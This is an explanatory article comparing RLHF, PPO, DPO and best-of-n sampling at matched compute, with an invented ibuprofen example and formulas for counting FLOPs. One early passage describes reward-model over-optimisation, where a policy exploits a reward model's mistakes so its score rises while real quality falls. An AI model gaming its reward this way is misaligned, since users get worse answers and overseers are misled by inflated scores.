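# Comparing inference-time and training-time alignment at equal compute

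## The two ways of aligning a model and the question of equal compute

Aligning a language model means getting it to give the responses people want, rather than just text that could plausibly come next. Training-time alignment does this by training the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Inference means running a finished model, and inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged but uses more computation on each answer. The simplest method is to draw several responses and keep the one that scores best. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call the two approaches "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on" solutions. A retrained model is efficient to run but hard to adapt to a different goal, while an add-on can be given a new goal without changing the model.

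The two methods also use compute at different times. Training takes a lot of compute once, then adds none to each answer. Drawing sixteen responses to every question needs no retraining, but it multiplies the compute for each answer by about sixteen for as long as the system runs. Comparing only the quality of the answers ignores this difference, so researchers try to compare the methods at equal compute. They usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer carries out. But "equal compute" has more than one reasonable definition, and the choice of definition can determine which method performs better.

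### One prompt and one reference policy

When someone asks a chat assistant whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with tablets for high blood pressure, the model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

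The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that both kinds of alignment start from. It has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to imitate good example answers, but has not yet learned from preference data.

The example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. Suppose that for the ibuprofen question the reference policy gives a careful answer (there is a possible interaction, ask a pharmacist) 20% of the time, a vague answer 50% of the time, and a wrong answer (no problem at all) 30% of the time. The policy already gives the careful answer sometimes, and either kind of alignment has to make it do so more often.

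### The reward model

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though few could write down a formula for a good answer. A reward model is trained on these preferences to score answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers then removed the SFT model's final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

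The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full. It puts the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of one point means that a predicted 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points means 88%. In the invented example, the careful answer scores 2, the vague one 1 and the wrong one 0.

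The score only predicts what people would say. Optimising for it too hard may produce responses that exploit its mistakes, so that the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this over-optimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

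### Changing the weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against the reward model, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts the final score from each point in a response. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted and lowers it for those that led to worse ones. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction since the batch began, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

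Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each step but not in total, so RLHF also penalizes the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. For a policy π, this is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It grows quickly when the new policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

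Put together, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution. Write the KL term as an average over responses, divide through by −β, and the task becomes minimising the average of log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]. The product in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the rescaled product, minus log Z(x), which no choice of π affects. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

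π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, the three answers in the example get weights of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which rescale to 47% careful, 43% vague and 10% wrong. A smaller β would favour the careful answer more strongly, and a very large one would leave the reference policy almost unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

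Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from this solution and runs it backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from another, and differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy's own log-ratios where the reward model's scores would go and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, by minimising

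−log σ(β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)]),

with y_c the response people chose and y_r the one they rejected. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which makes it much cheaper than PPO. It also leaves no separate scorer behind, so anyone who wants to pit best-of-n against a DPO model generally has to get a reward model from somewhere else and account for it.

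The result of either procedure is the tuned policy, which answers a prompt with a single draw.

### Using the score at inference time

Best-of-n is the simplest alternative and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n responses independently from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, groups best-of-n with older reranking methods, which rank finished candidates and keep the top ones. The candidates may come from any generator, and the scores may come from a reward model, a checker for math solutions or a hand-built formula.

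Guided search steers a response while it is being generated. Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer, which estimates the reward an unfinished response would earn if the reference policy wrote the rest. Token-by-token decoding with this scorer adds a multiple of its estimate to the log-probability of each possible next token and samples from the result. Blockwise decoding draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and continues from there. If each block is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-K. Another kind of search revises finished drafts. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) cuts a draft at a random point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. If the two drafts are equally long, the new one replaces the old whenever it scores at least as well, and otherwise with probability exp(−gap/β), where gap is the difference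 between their scores.

These methods address the same problem as PPO, though they look very different. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines inference-time alignment by the same objective, reward minus β times KL, which has the same reweighted reference policy as its solution. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Training stores an approximation of it in the weights and reuses it for every prompt, while inference-time sampling builds a new approximation for each prompt. Faria and Smith argue that the trained approximation must give up some accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average, whereas the sampled one can keep improving on a particular prompt with more compute.

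Best-of-n fits this picture only loosely. As the number of steps grows, the draft-revising search converges to a fixed target, with β chosen beforehand. Best-of-n has no fixed target, because raising n keeps moving it towards higher scores, roughly as if β were shrinking. So n sets both how much compute best-of-n uses and how strongly it optimizes for the reward model's score. In RLHF, β sets the strength of optimization, and generating an answer takes one draw whatever the value of β. This difference causes much of the difficulty in comparing the methods.

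### How many samples is one tuned answer worth?

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, proposes a convenient unit. Writing about image generators, he defines the exchange rate as the smallest number of samples at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as one image from the model trained with reinforcement learning. For language models the definition carries over directly:

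n* = the smallest n for which best-of-n from the reference policy is as good as one sample from the tuned policy.

Someone or something has to judge whether one method is "as good" as another. Bhatnagar distinguishes the picker, which chooses among the candidates, from the judge, which decides how good the chosen one is. The judge's verdicts are often reported as a win rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers one policy's response to another's. Best-of-n can have a win rate and a KL divergence without any training. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) explains that this is because an inference-time algorithm turns one policy into another, and its output is a sample from the new policy.

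Real training never reaches π* exactly. Suppose that, in the invented example, the tuned policy matches π*'s shares of careful, vague and wrong answers but also opens every response with "Great question!". The reference policy does this half the time, whatever the content. The opening affects neither the reward nor the judge's choice. The judge always prefers careful to vague and vague to wrong, and counts a tie as half a win. With only one prompt, the win rate is the share of repeated draws that the policy wins.

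| Policy | Careful | Vague | Wrong | Win rate against reference | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, one sample | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Tuned, one sample | 47% | 43% | 10% | 68% | 0.93 |
| Best-of-2 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 64% | 0.16 |
| Best-of-3 | 49% | 48% | 3% | 71% | 0.36 |
| Best-of-7 | 79% | 21% | under 0.1% | 83% | 0.90 |

An inference-matched comparison gives both sides the same FLOPs per prompt, leaving out the compute used for training and scoring. The tuned policy wins easily on this basis, because the reference policy gets only one draw, which is careful 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the tuned policy. A total-matched comparison also spreads the training compute over the prompts the model will serve. If training used as much compute as generating a million responses, then over 10,000 prompts it amounts to 100 responses per prompt. Best-of-n sampling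 from the reference policy can then use 101 draws, and the best of 101 is practically always careful. Over ten million prompts, the training compute amounts to only a tenth of a response per prompt, and the tuned policy is ahead again.

Matching on KL divergence favours best-of-7, whereas matching on inference compute favours the tuned policy. Best-of-7 has moved about as far from the reference policy as the tuned policy has, and it is careful 79% of the time. The tuned policy does worse in this comparison because its greeting accounts for 0.69 of its 0.93 nats and improves nothing. Without the greeting, the tuned policy would be exactly π*, at 0.23 nats, and no policy that close to the reference could have a higher average reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation two different methods have done, partly because a policy can change in ways that have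 nothing to do with the reward. An equal-KL comparison measures how much each method gains for a given amount of change, but it ignores the fact that best-of-7 uses seven times the inference compute.

The remaining option is to fix the win rate and compare how much compute each method uses. Best-of-2 falls short of the tuned policy's 68% win rate and best-of-3 passes it, so the smallest sufficient n is n* = 3. Quality is then roughly equal by construction, and best-of-3 sampling uses about three times as much compute per prompt as the tuned policy.

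That figure depends on the picker ranking answers as the judge does. Suppose best-of-n uses a flawed reward model that ranks vague answers above careful ones, while the tuned policy was trained with a sound one. The win rate of best-of-n then rises to about 57% at n = 3 and falls back towards 55% as n grows, because larger samples nearly always contain a vague answer, which the picker returns. The win rate never reaches 68%, so n* does not exist. Even with a perfect picker, n* does not exist if the reference policy gives no careful answers, since best-of-n can only return what the reference policy has written.

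## Setting up a fair pair

In the ibuprofen example, both methods started from the same policy and used the same scores until the last case. Researchers comparing real models have to arrange this themselves, and a careless set-up can change the result more than the choice of method does. They therefore have several decisions to make before counting FLOPs.

### One checkpoint and one set of preferences

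Best-of-n should sample from the exact checkpoint where preference training began. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how much the checkpoint matters. They ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons that rate answers for helpfulness and safety, and got a safety rate of 55.4%. When they first gave the model another round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. Comparing that second DPO model with best-of-n from the original SFT model would credit preference training with gains that came from the extra SFT. A matched pair is easy to assemble when developers publish the model after each training stage, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Tülu 3.

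The preference data should match too. The cleanest way to do this is to train DPO and a reward model on the same pairs, then use that reward model for best-of-n. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data in this way when they compared two training methods in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, they ran both DPO and PPO on each of five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher on a suite of eleven benchmarks. In a separate comparison of 14 datasets, all using DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, so a difference in data could easily outweigh a difference between methods.

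A reward model can also bring in outside information. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that PPO has an unfair advantage over DPO if its reward model learned from a larger dataset. The argument applies at least as strongly to best-of-n, where the reward model picks every answer. The paper also tests two training methods that use a reward model. Replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with one of 8 billion raised their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with a fixed competitor's, from 34.7% to 39.2% and from 35.5% to 41.8%. Both gains were larger than the gap of less than a point between the methods with the smaller reward model.

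A larger reward model brings more information from its own pretraining, so using the same preference pairs for both methods doesn't guarantee that they have the same information. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same pairs and had each pick from the same 16 responses to each prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 60.5% with the smaller reward model and 67.0% with the larger. A strict comparison would build the reward model from the shared SFT checkpoint. A larger one is fine if the tuned policy was also trained against it.

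### Four cells and the questions they answer

Each of the two policies can answer with one sample or with the best of n, which gives four cells. For the ibuprofen example, with n = 7 and a picker that ranks answers correctly, the cells are as follows.

| Comparison | What it asks | Careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with 1, tuned with 1 | What does training add to a single answer? | 20% v 47% |
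| Reference with 1, reference with 7 | What does sampling add without training? | 20% v 79% |
| Reference with 7, tuned with 1 | Can sampling replace training? | 79% v 47% |
| Reference with 7, tuned with 7 | Does training still help if one samples anyway? | 79% v 99% |
| Tuned with 1, tuned with 7 | Does sampling still help after training? | 47% v 99% |
| Reference with 1, tuned with 7 | What do the two add together? | 20% v 99% |

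The reference policy with seven samples beats the tuned policy with one but loses to the tuned policy with seven. These results are consistent because only the second comparison gives both policies the same number of draws. Researchers who ran only one comparison could conclude either that sampling beats training or the reverse, depending on which they ran. With an accurate picker, extra draws never make the selected answer worse, so a tuned policy that beats the reference policy's best-of-n with one sample must also beat it with n. The two comparisons can therefore disagree only in the way they do here. This isn't guaranteed with a flawed picker, because extra draws can then make the selected answer worse.

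Even when both sides get n samples, the result may not hold for every n. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, and counted the problems that at least one of k programs solved. This is equivalent to best-of-k with a perfect picker.

| Model | 10 programs | 100 programs | 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
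| PPO, basic version | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO, improved version | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO leads the SFT model at 10 and 100 programs, then falls behind at 1,000. The improved version of PPO leads throughout. The SFT model needs 100 programs to match 10 from basic PPO, but even 1,000 aren't enough to match 100 from the improved version. So how many samples it takes to substitute for training depends on how good the training was.

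With a real reward model as the picker, the answer can also change with the task. Ivison and colleagues used the same 13-billion-parameter reward model for best-of-16 and for PPO, both starting from the same SFT model:

| Method | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 46.0% | 5.0% |
| SFT, best-of-16 | 60.5% | 20.5% |
| PPO, one answer | 53.0% | 26.1% |

Sampling beats training on math but loses to it on chat, although it draws 16 responses in both cases. The best-of-16 results cover only the SFT model, so there is no result for a tuned policy with 16 samples. The overall averages, 56.9 for best-of-16 and 62.2 for PPO, aren't comparable because the first covers eight benchmarks and the second eleven, and on coding best-of-16 got one attempt per problem while PPO got ten.

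### Giving training its best settings

The two versions of PPO in the CodeContest table differ only in a few details of training. Xu and colleagues added these one at a time, and the effect was even larger on APPS, another programming benchmark. Given five attempts at each introductory problem, the SFT model solved 38.6%, while basic PPO solved 18.0%, so training had made the model much worse. Rescaling PPO's estimates of how much better or worse each token did than predicted brought the figure back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Finally, they let the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy, which gave 44.4%. (After that last change, the penalty no longer measures distance from the starting checkpoint, so an equal-KL comparison would have to measure that distance separately.)

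No single recipe works for every setup, though. Ivison and colleagues found that collecting responses in batches of 512 prompts rather than 64 lowered their average score from 61.7 to 61.1. They kept each weight update at 64 responses, so this isn't quite the change that Xu and colleagues made. The best KL penalty depended on the reward model, and the larger one worked with a weaker penalty. The best stopping point depended on the test. Over three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, while GSM8K peaked after one pass and IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, peaked after half a pass. For DPO they adopted an earlier recipe that had worked in pilot runs, so some of PPO's 0.7-point lead may come from the settings.

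Those results date from 2024, but newer work suggests that DPO is sensitive too. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes across a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win roughly 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over SFT was only 176 points. The worst settings scored below the SFT model, so a single reference sample is enough to match them and the exchange rate n* is 1. Poor training settings therefore make best-of-n appear to need little compute to match DPO.

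Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings also don't transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. The loss on held-out preference pairs doesn't identify good settings either. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average result of 0.62 for chat quality, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 is the worst. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best one for tests with fixed answers. Partial runs can reduce the compute needed for the search, since they gave useful rankings after 20–30% of training.

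Training every method for the same number of steps does not replace this search. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) gave several DPO variants a second pass through the data to match the number of training steps their own method took. One variant's win rate against plain DPO fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, while another's rose from 53.7% to 59.5%, which reversed their order. It is fairer to let each method stop where it performs best and then count the compute it used.

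Careful tuning has also shrunk many claimed differences between training methods. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compares DPO with its relatives under one protocol and finds that, after tuning, the others do about as well as DPO or worse. A well-tuned DPO model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for that family, but not for PPO, at least on code.

### Offline and online DPO

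In this comparison, "DPO" can mean two rather different methods. The original method is offline and learns from a fixed set of pairs, which other models may have generated. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, a reward model usually ranks them, the policy trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

Bai and colleagues ran three such rounds. In each, the policy wrote one new response per prompt, a small reward model ranked it alongside the two already in the dataset, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of the three. Online DPO reached 33.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.5% for offline DPO. A best-of-n result between those two numbers would win or lose depending on which version of DPO the researchers picked.

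Online training doesn't always fix DPO's poor performance. In another CodeContest test, Xu and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the problem's public tests, and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, offline DPO none, iterative DPO 3.2%, and PPO 22.4%. Training would have looked useless if DPO had been the only training method in the comparison.

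The best-of-n reward model should depend on the kind of DPO in the comparison. Offline DPO learns only from the preference pairs, so best-of-n should use a reward model trained only on those pairs. Online DPO learns from a reward model's rankings of fresh responses, so best-of-n should use that same reward model. A total-matched comparison must also count the compute that online DPO uses for sampling and scoring during training.

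The phrase "DPO with best-of-n" can also mislead, because Bai and colleagues use best-of-5 to make better training data. In their offline version, the SFT model writes five responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected pair. This lifted offline DPO from 22.5% to 26.0%. In the online version, best-of-5 supplies stronger responses to learn from, and the score rose from 33.2% to 34.1%. They left best-of-n out at evaluation so that every method faced the same standard test. Both results therefore belong in the cell for a tuned policy with one sample.

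### A temperature for each cell

Temperature controls how varied a model's samples are. A temperature of τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all n responses are the same and best-of-n is no better than a single response. A low temperature often improves a single answer, but best-of-n needs some variety among its samples.

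In the ibuprofen example, if we treat each answer as a single token, best-of-7 has a wide lead over the tuned policy at a shared temperature of 1. At 0.5 they are nearly tied, with best-of-7 careful 54% of the time and the tuned policy 53%, even though the weights, the picker and n are the same. At very high temperatures, real models start to make mistakes and become incoherent. A fair comparison uses the best temperature for each of the four cells, found using prompts outside the test set. Ivison and colleagues drew all their best-of-16 samples at 0.7, so a better temperature might have raised those scores.

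### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did best-of-n sample from the checkpoint where preference training started?
- Did both sides use the same preference data? If the reward model was larger or had seen more data, did the tuned policy train against it too?
- Which of the four cells did the researchers fill, and does their conclusion need one they left empty?
- How hard did they search for training settings? *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a reasonable minimum: seven values of β at one learning rate, then four more learning rates for the best two.
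- What did they use to choose the settings? In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the criterion is win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, with no access to test scores.
- Did they repeat the training? In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), five runs of plain DPO on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The largest gain by a DPO variant, 4.1 points, was not significant after correction for the number of variants.
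- Was the DPO offline or online, and did it have its own search? *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes sweeps of learning rate, KL penalty and batch size for both kinds.
- Did each cell have its own temperature?
- Do the scores for both sides come from the same tasks, the same number of attempts and the same judge, and is that judge separate from the picker?

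## Counting FLOPs for samples, reward-model calls and training

In the ibuprofen example, every draw used the same amount of compute and scoring used none. Real reward models can be as large as the policy or larger, and some search methods call them at every token. Counting only the samples can therefore understate the compute for inference-time alignment by a factor of two, and sometimes far more. A better count requires only the size of each model and the number of tokens it processes.

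### Two FLOPs per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of matrices of weights. To process one token, it multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running total. With two operations per weight, a forward pass takes about 2P FLOPs per token for a model with P parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass, while training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error changes with each weight and with each layer's input. Each of these two calculations takes another 2P FLOPs, so training takes about 6P FLOPs per token.

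*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trains small language models to play chess, uses this rule for every stage of training. The rule suits dense models, in which every token passes through nearly all the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so for them P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those each token uses. In *SOPO* (2026), Dong, Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find unsupported claims in text, with hints from a teacher model that has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. If P is the number of active parameters, the teacher used 3.46 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOPs) during training. If P were all 80 billion, the figure would be about 92 exaFLOPs, more than four times what the student used.

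The 2P rule also undercounts FLOPs for long contexts. Attention compares each token with every token before it, and the rule leaves these comparisons out because they don't involve any weights. They add about 4 × layers × width × position FLOPs per token, where width is the length of the vector that represents a token. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, they add about 1% over a 700-token text and 13% over 8,000 tokens. Over a text of around 61,000 tokens, they take as many FLOPs as the 2P rule counts.

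The rule also assumes a key-value cache. Attention needs a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token, and these don't change as the text gets longer. Inference software normally stores them, so each new token needs only its own pass through the weights. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

Leaving out the cache can badly distort a comparison. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that online DPO uses 688 times as much compute as SFT. It counts each sampled response as 256 full forward passes (its formula actually gives 240), which is roughly what generation takes without a cache. With a cache, a response takes about as much compute as one pass. SFT takes the equivalent of three forward passes per example, so the estimate for online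 DPO comes to about 2,065 passes, of which the eight sampled responses account for 2,048. Counting those responses as eight passes instead reduces the total to 25, or about 8 times SFT. Online DPO would then use about 4 times as much compute as the paper's own method, which the paper puts at 2.1 times SFT, instead of over 300 times as much.

### Best-of-n and its reward model

Let the prompt have q tokens and the response s tokens. One sample costs

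2P(q + s).

For best-of-n, the policy can process the prompt once and reuse its cache for all n responses, so generation costs

2P(q + ns).

A reward model with R parameters then has to process each response, usually with the prompt in front of it. If it starts from the beginning every time, scoring costs

2Rn(q + s).

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, a 200-token prompt and 500-token responses, one sample takes 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 700 = 1.12 × 10¹³ FLOPs, a unit called the "single sample" here. Generating 16 responses takes 1.31 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 11.7 single samples, which is less than 16 because the policy processes the prompt only once. Scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 1.79 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, more than generating them, and brings the total to 27.7 single samples. With a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the total falls to 13.7.

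Dividing the formulas by the cost of one sample gives the general result in single samples:

(q + ns)/(q + s) + nR/P.

The second term depends only on n and the relative sizes of the reward model and the policy. If the two models are the same size, scoring each candidate adds as much compute as drawing one sample from the policy, regardless of text length.

| Picker | Cost of best-of-16, in single samples | Largest n for the cost of 16 single samples |
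|---|---|---|
| Checker with negligible cost | 11.7 | 22 |
| 1B reward model | 13.7 | 18 |
| 8B reward model | 27.7 | 9 |
| 70B reward model | 151.7 | 1 |

With the same compute, one method can choose from 22 responses, while another can't choose between even two. A larger reward model has to pick much more accurately to make up for having fewer candidates. Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter policy did better on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one, but at the text lengths used here, the larger model would raise the compute for best-of-16 from 27.7 to 97.9 times that of a single sample.

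The reward model can also process the prompt once and reuse the result, as long as the prompt comes first in its input. Scoring then takes 2R(q + ns) FLOPs, and the compute for best-of-16 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model falls from 27.7 to 23.4 times that of a single sample. The reduction is larger when the prompt is long and the responses are short. Dong and colleagues estimate that about 40% of their teacher's input was a shared, cacheable opening, though they didn't subtract it from their FLOP count. Caching avoids running the prompt through the weights again, but each new token must still attend to the stored prompt tokens.

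### Calling the scorer more often

Guided search calls its scorer many times per response. With K candidates for each block, blockwise decoding generates Ks tokens, the same number as best-of-K, so generation takes 2P(q + Ks) FLOPs. If the scorer keeps its cache, it processes only the new tokens at each step and takes 2R(q + Ks) FLOPs.

If the scorer has no cache, it processes the prompt and everything written so far for each candidate at every step. With blocks of b tokens there are s/b steps, and scoring costs

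2RK(s/b)[q + (s + b)/2].

The term in square brackets is the average length of the text that the scorer processes. Shorter blocks give the search more chances to steer, but the scorer then processes the same text more often. In the running example, with K = 16, blocks of 50 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter scorer, the total compute equals that of 23.4 single samples with a cache and 120.3 without one.

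Token-by-token methods score candidate tokens at each step of generation. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate value model to score only the k tokens with the highest probability under the policy. All other tokens get the average of those k scores. If m and v are the costs of processing one token with the policy and the value model, the paper gives costs proportional to m for a tuned policy, n(m + v) for best-of-n and m + kv for its own method, each multiplied by the square of the response length. With caching, the cost is closer to proportional to the length, but the ratios stay the same.

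In the notation used here, scoring k candidates at each step costs

2P(q + s) + 2R(q + ks).

The policy generates only one response, so the method needs little compute when the scorer is small. With k = 20, it uses as many FLOPs as 2.8 single samples with a 1-billion-parameter scorer and 15.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one. This is why Han and colleagues can claim results comparable to best-of-128 with at least six times fewer FLOPs. A scorer could also estimate the values of all possible next tokens in one pass, which would remove k from the formula. Han and colleagues decided against this because such a scorer is harder to train when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens.

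Faria and Smith use a search that revises a draft, rewriting half the response per step on average. They estimate that a given number of steps needs roughly half the FLOPs of the same number of independent samples.

A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score. For a judge with G parameters, i tokens of instructions and w tokens of written assessment, scoring n responses costs

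2Gn(i + q + s + w).

Suppose the instructions take 200 tokens and the assessment 500. An 8-billion-parameter judge then processes 1,400 tokens per response, twice as many as an ordinary reward model, and best-of-16 uses as much compute as 43.7 single samples. Some judges compare two responses at a time instead. Choosing the best of 16 by knockout takes 15 comparisons, which brings the total to 52.4 single samples. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons and brings the total to 337.4.

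| Method | 1B scorer | 8B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, one score per response | 13.7 | 27.7 |
| Blockwise, 16 candidates per 50-token block, with cache | 13.2 | 23.4 |
| The same, without scorer cache | 25.3 | 120.3 |
| 20 candidate tokens per step, with cache | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| The same, without scorer cache | 805 | 6,437 |
| Best-of-16, judge writes 500 tokens per response | 15.7 | 43.7 |
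| Best-of-16, judge compares every pair | 52.4 | 337.4 |

The unit of compute here is one sample from the 8-billion-parameter policy. The total depends less on how often the method calls the scorer than on whether the scorer has a cache. With a cache, blockwise search uses slightly less compute than ordinary best-of-16, even though it calls the scorer ten times as often. Papers that report FLOPs for guided search should therefore include whether the scorer kept its cache and whether the count is for the code used in the experiments or a more efficient version.

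### What each training method runs

The same rule gives the compute for training. A pass that only produces a score or a probability takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and a pass that also updates the weights takes 6.

DPO trains the policy on both responses in each preference pair. It also runs the reference policy on both, forward only, to get the probabilities used in the loss. Chittepu and colleagues give matching counts for one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary DPO: 121,280 sequences with a backward pass and 121,280 with only a forward pass. Each token therefore takes 6P + 2P = 8P FLOPs. Since the reference policy never changes, developers can store its probabilities and skip the 2P in later epochs. Deng and colleagues put DPO at twice the compute of SFT because it trains on two responses instead of one. Including the reference passes raises the ratio to about 2.7.

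A reward model also trains on both responses but needs no reference policy, so training takes 6R FLOPs per token. If the reward model is as large as the policy, this takes three quarters as much compute as one epoch of DPO on the same pairs. Best-of-n avoids this training only if somebody has already trained the reward model for another purpose, although it is often described as free of training.

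PPO runs more models. Each response takes a forward pass through the policy (to generate it), the reward model, the reference policy and the value function. The policy and the value function then train on it. If V is the size of the value function and each batch gets e rounds of updates, the cost per token is

4P + 2R + 2V + e(6P + 6V).

With four models of equal size, the total is 20P for one round of updates and 56P for four rounds, so a paper that reports only the number of responses leaves out much of the compute.

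Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, has no value function. It generates several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* puts its compute at 10P FLOPs per token: 2P for generation, 2P for the reference policy and 6P for the update. Without a reference policy, the total is 8P. Neither total includes a reward model, because the paper's rewards come from a rule that checks chess moves. A reward model as large as the policy would add 2P.

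The next table gives the compute for one training item as a multiple of the compute for a single sample, assuming that all models are the same size, all texts are the same length and each response has its own copy of the prompt.

| Training item | Forward only | Forward and backward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one response | none | policy | 3 |
| Reward model, one pair | none | reward model, twice | 6 |
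| Offline DPO, one pair | reference, twice | policy, twice | 8 |
| Online DPO, one new pair | generation, reward model and reference, twice each | policy, twice | 12 |
| GRPO with a rule for rewards, one response | generation, reference | policy | 5 |
| PPO with one round of updates, one response | generation, reward model, reference, value function | policy, value function | 10 |

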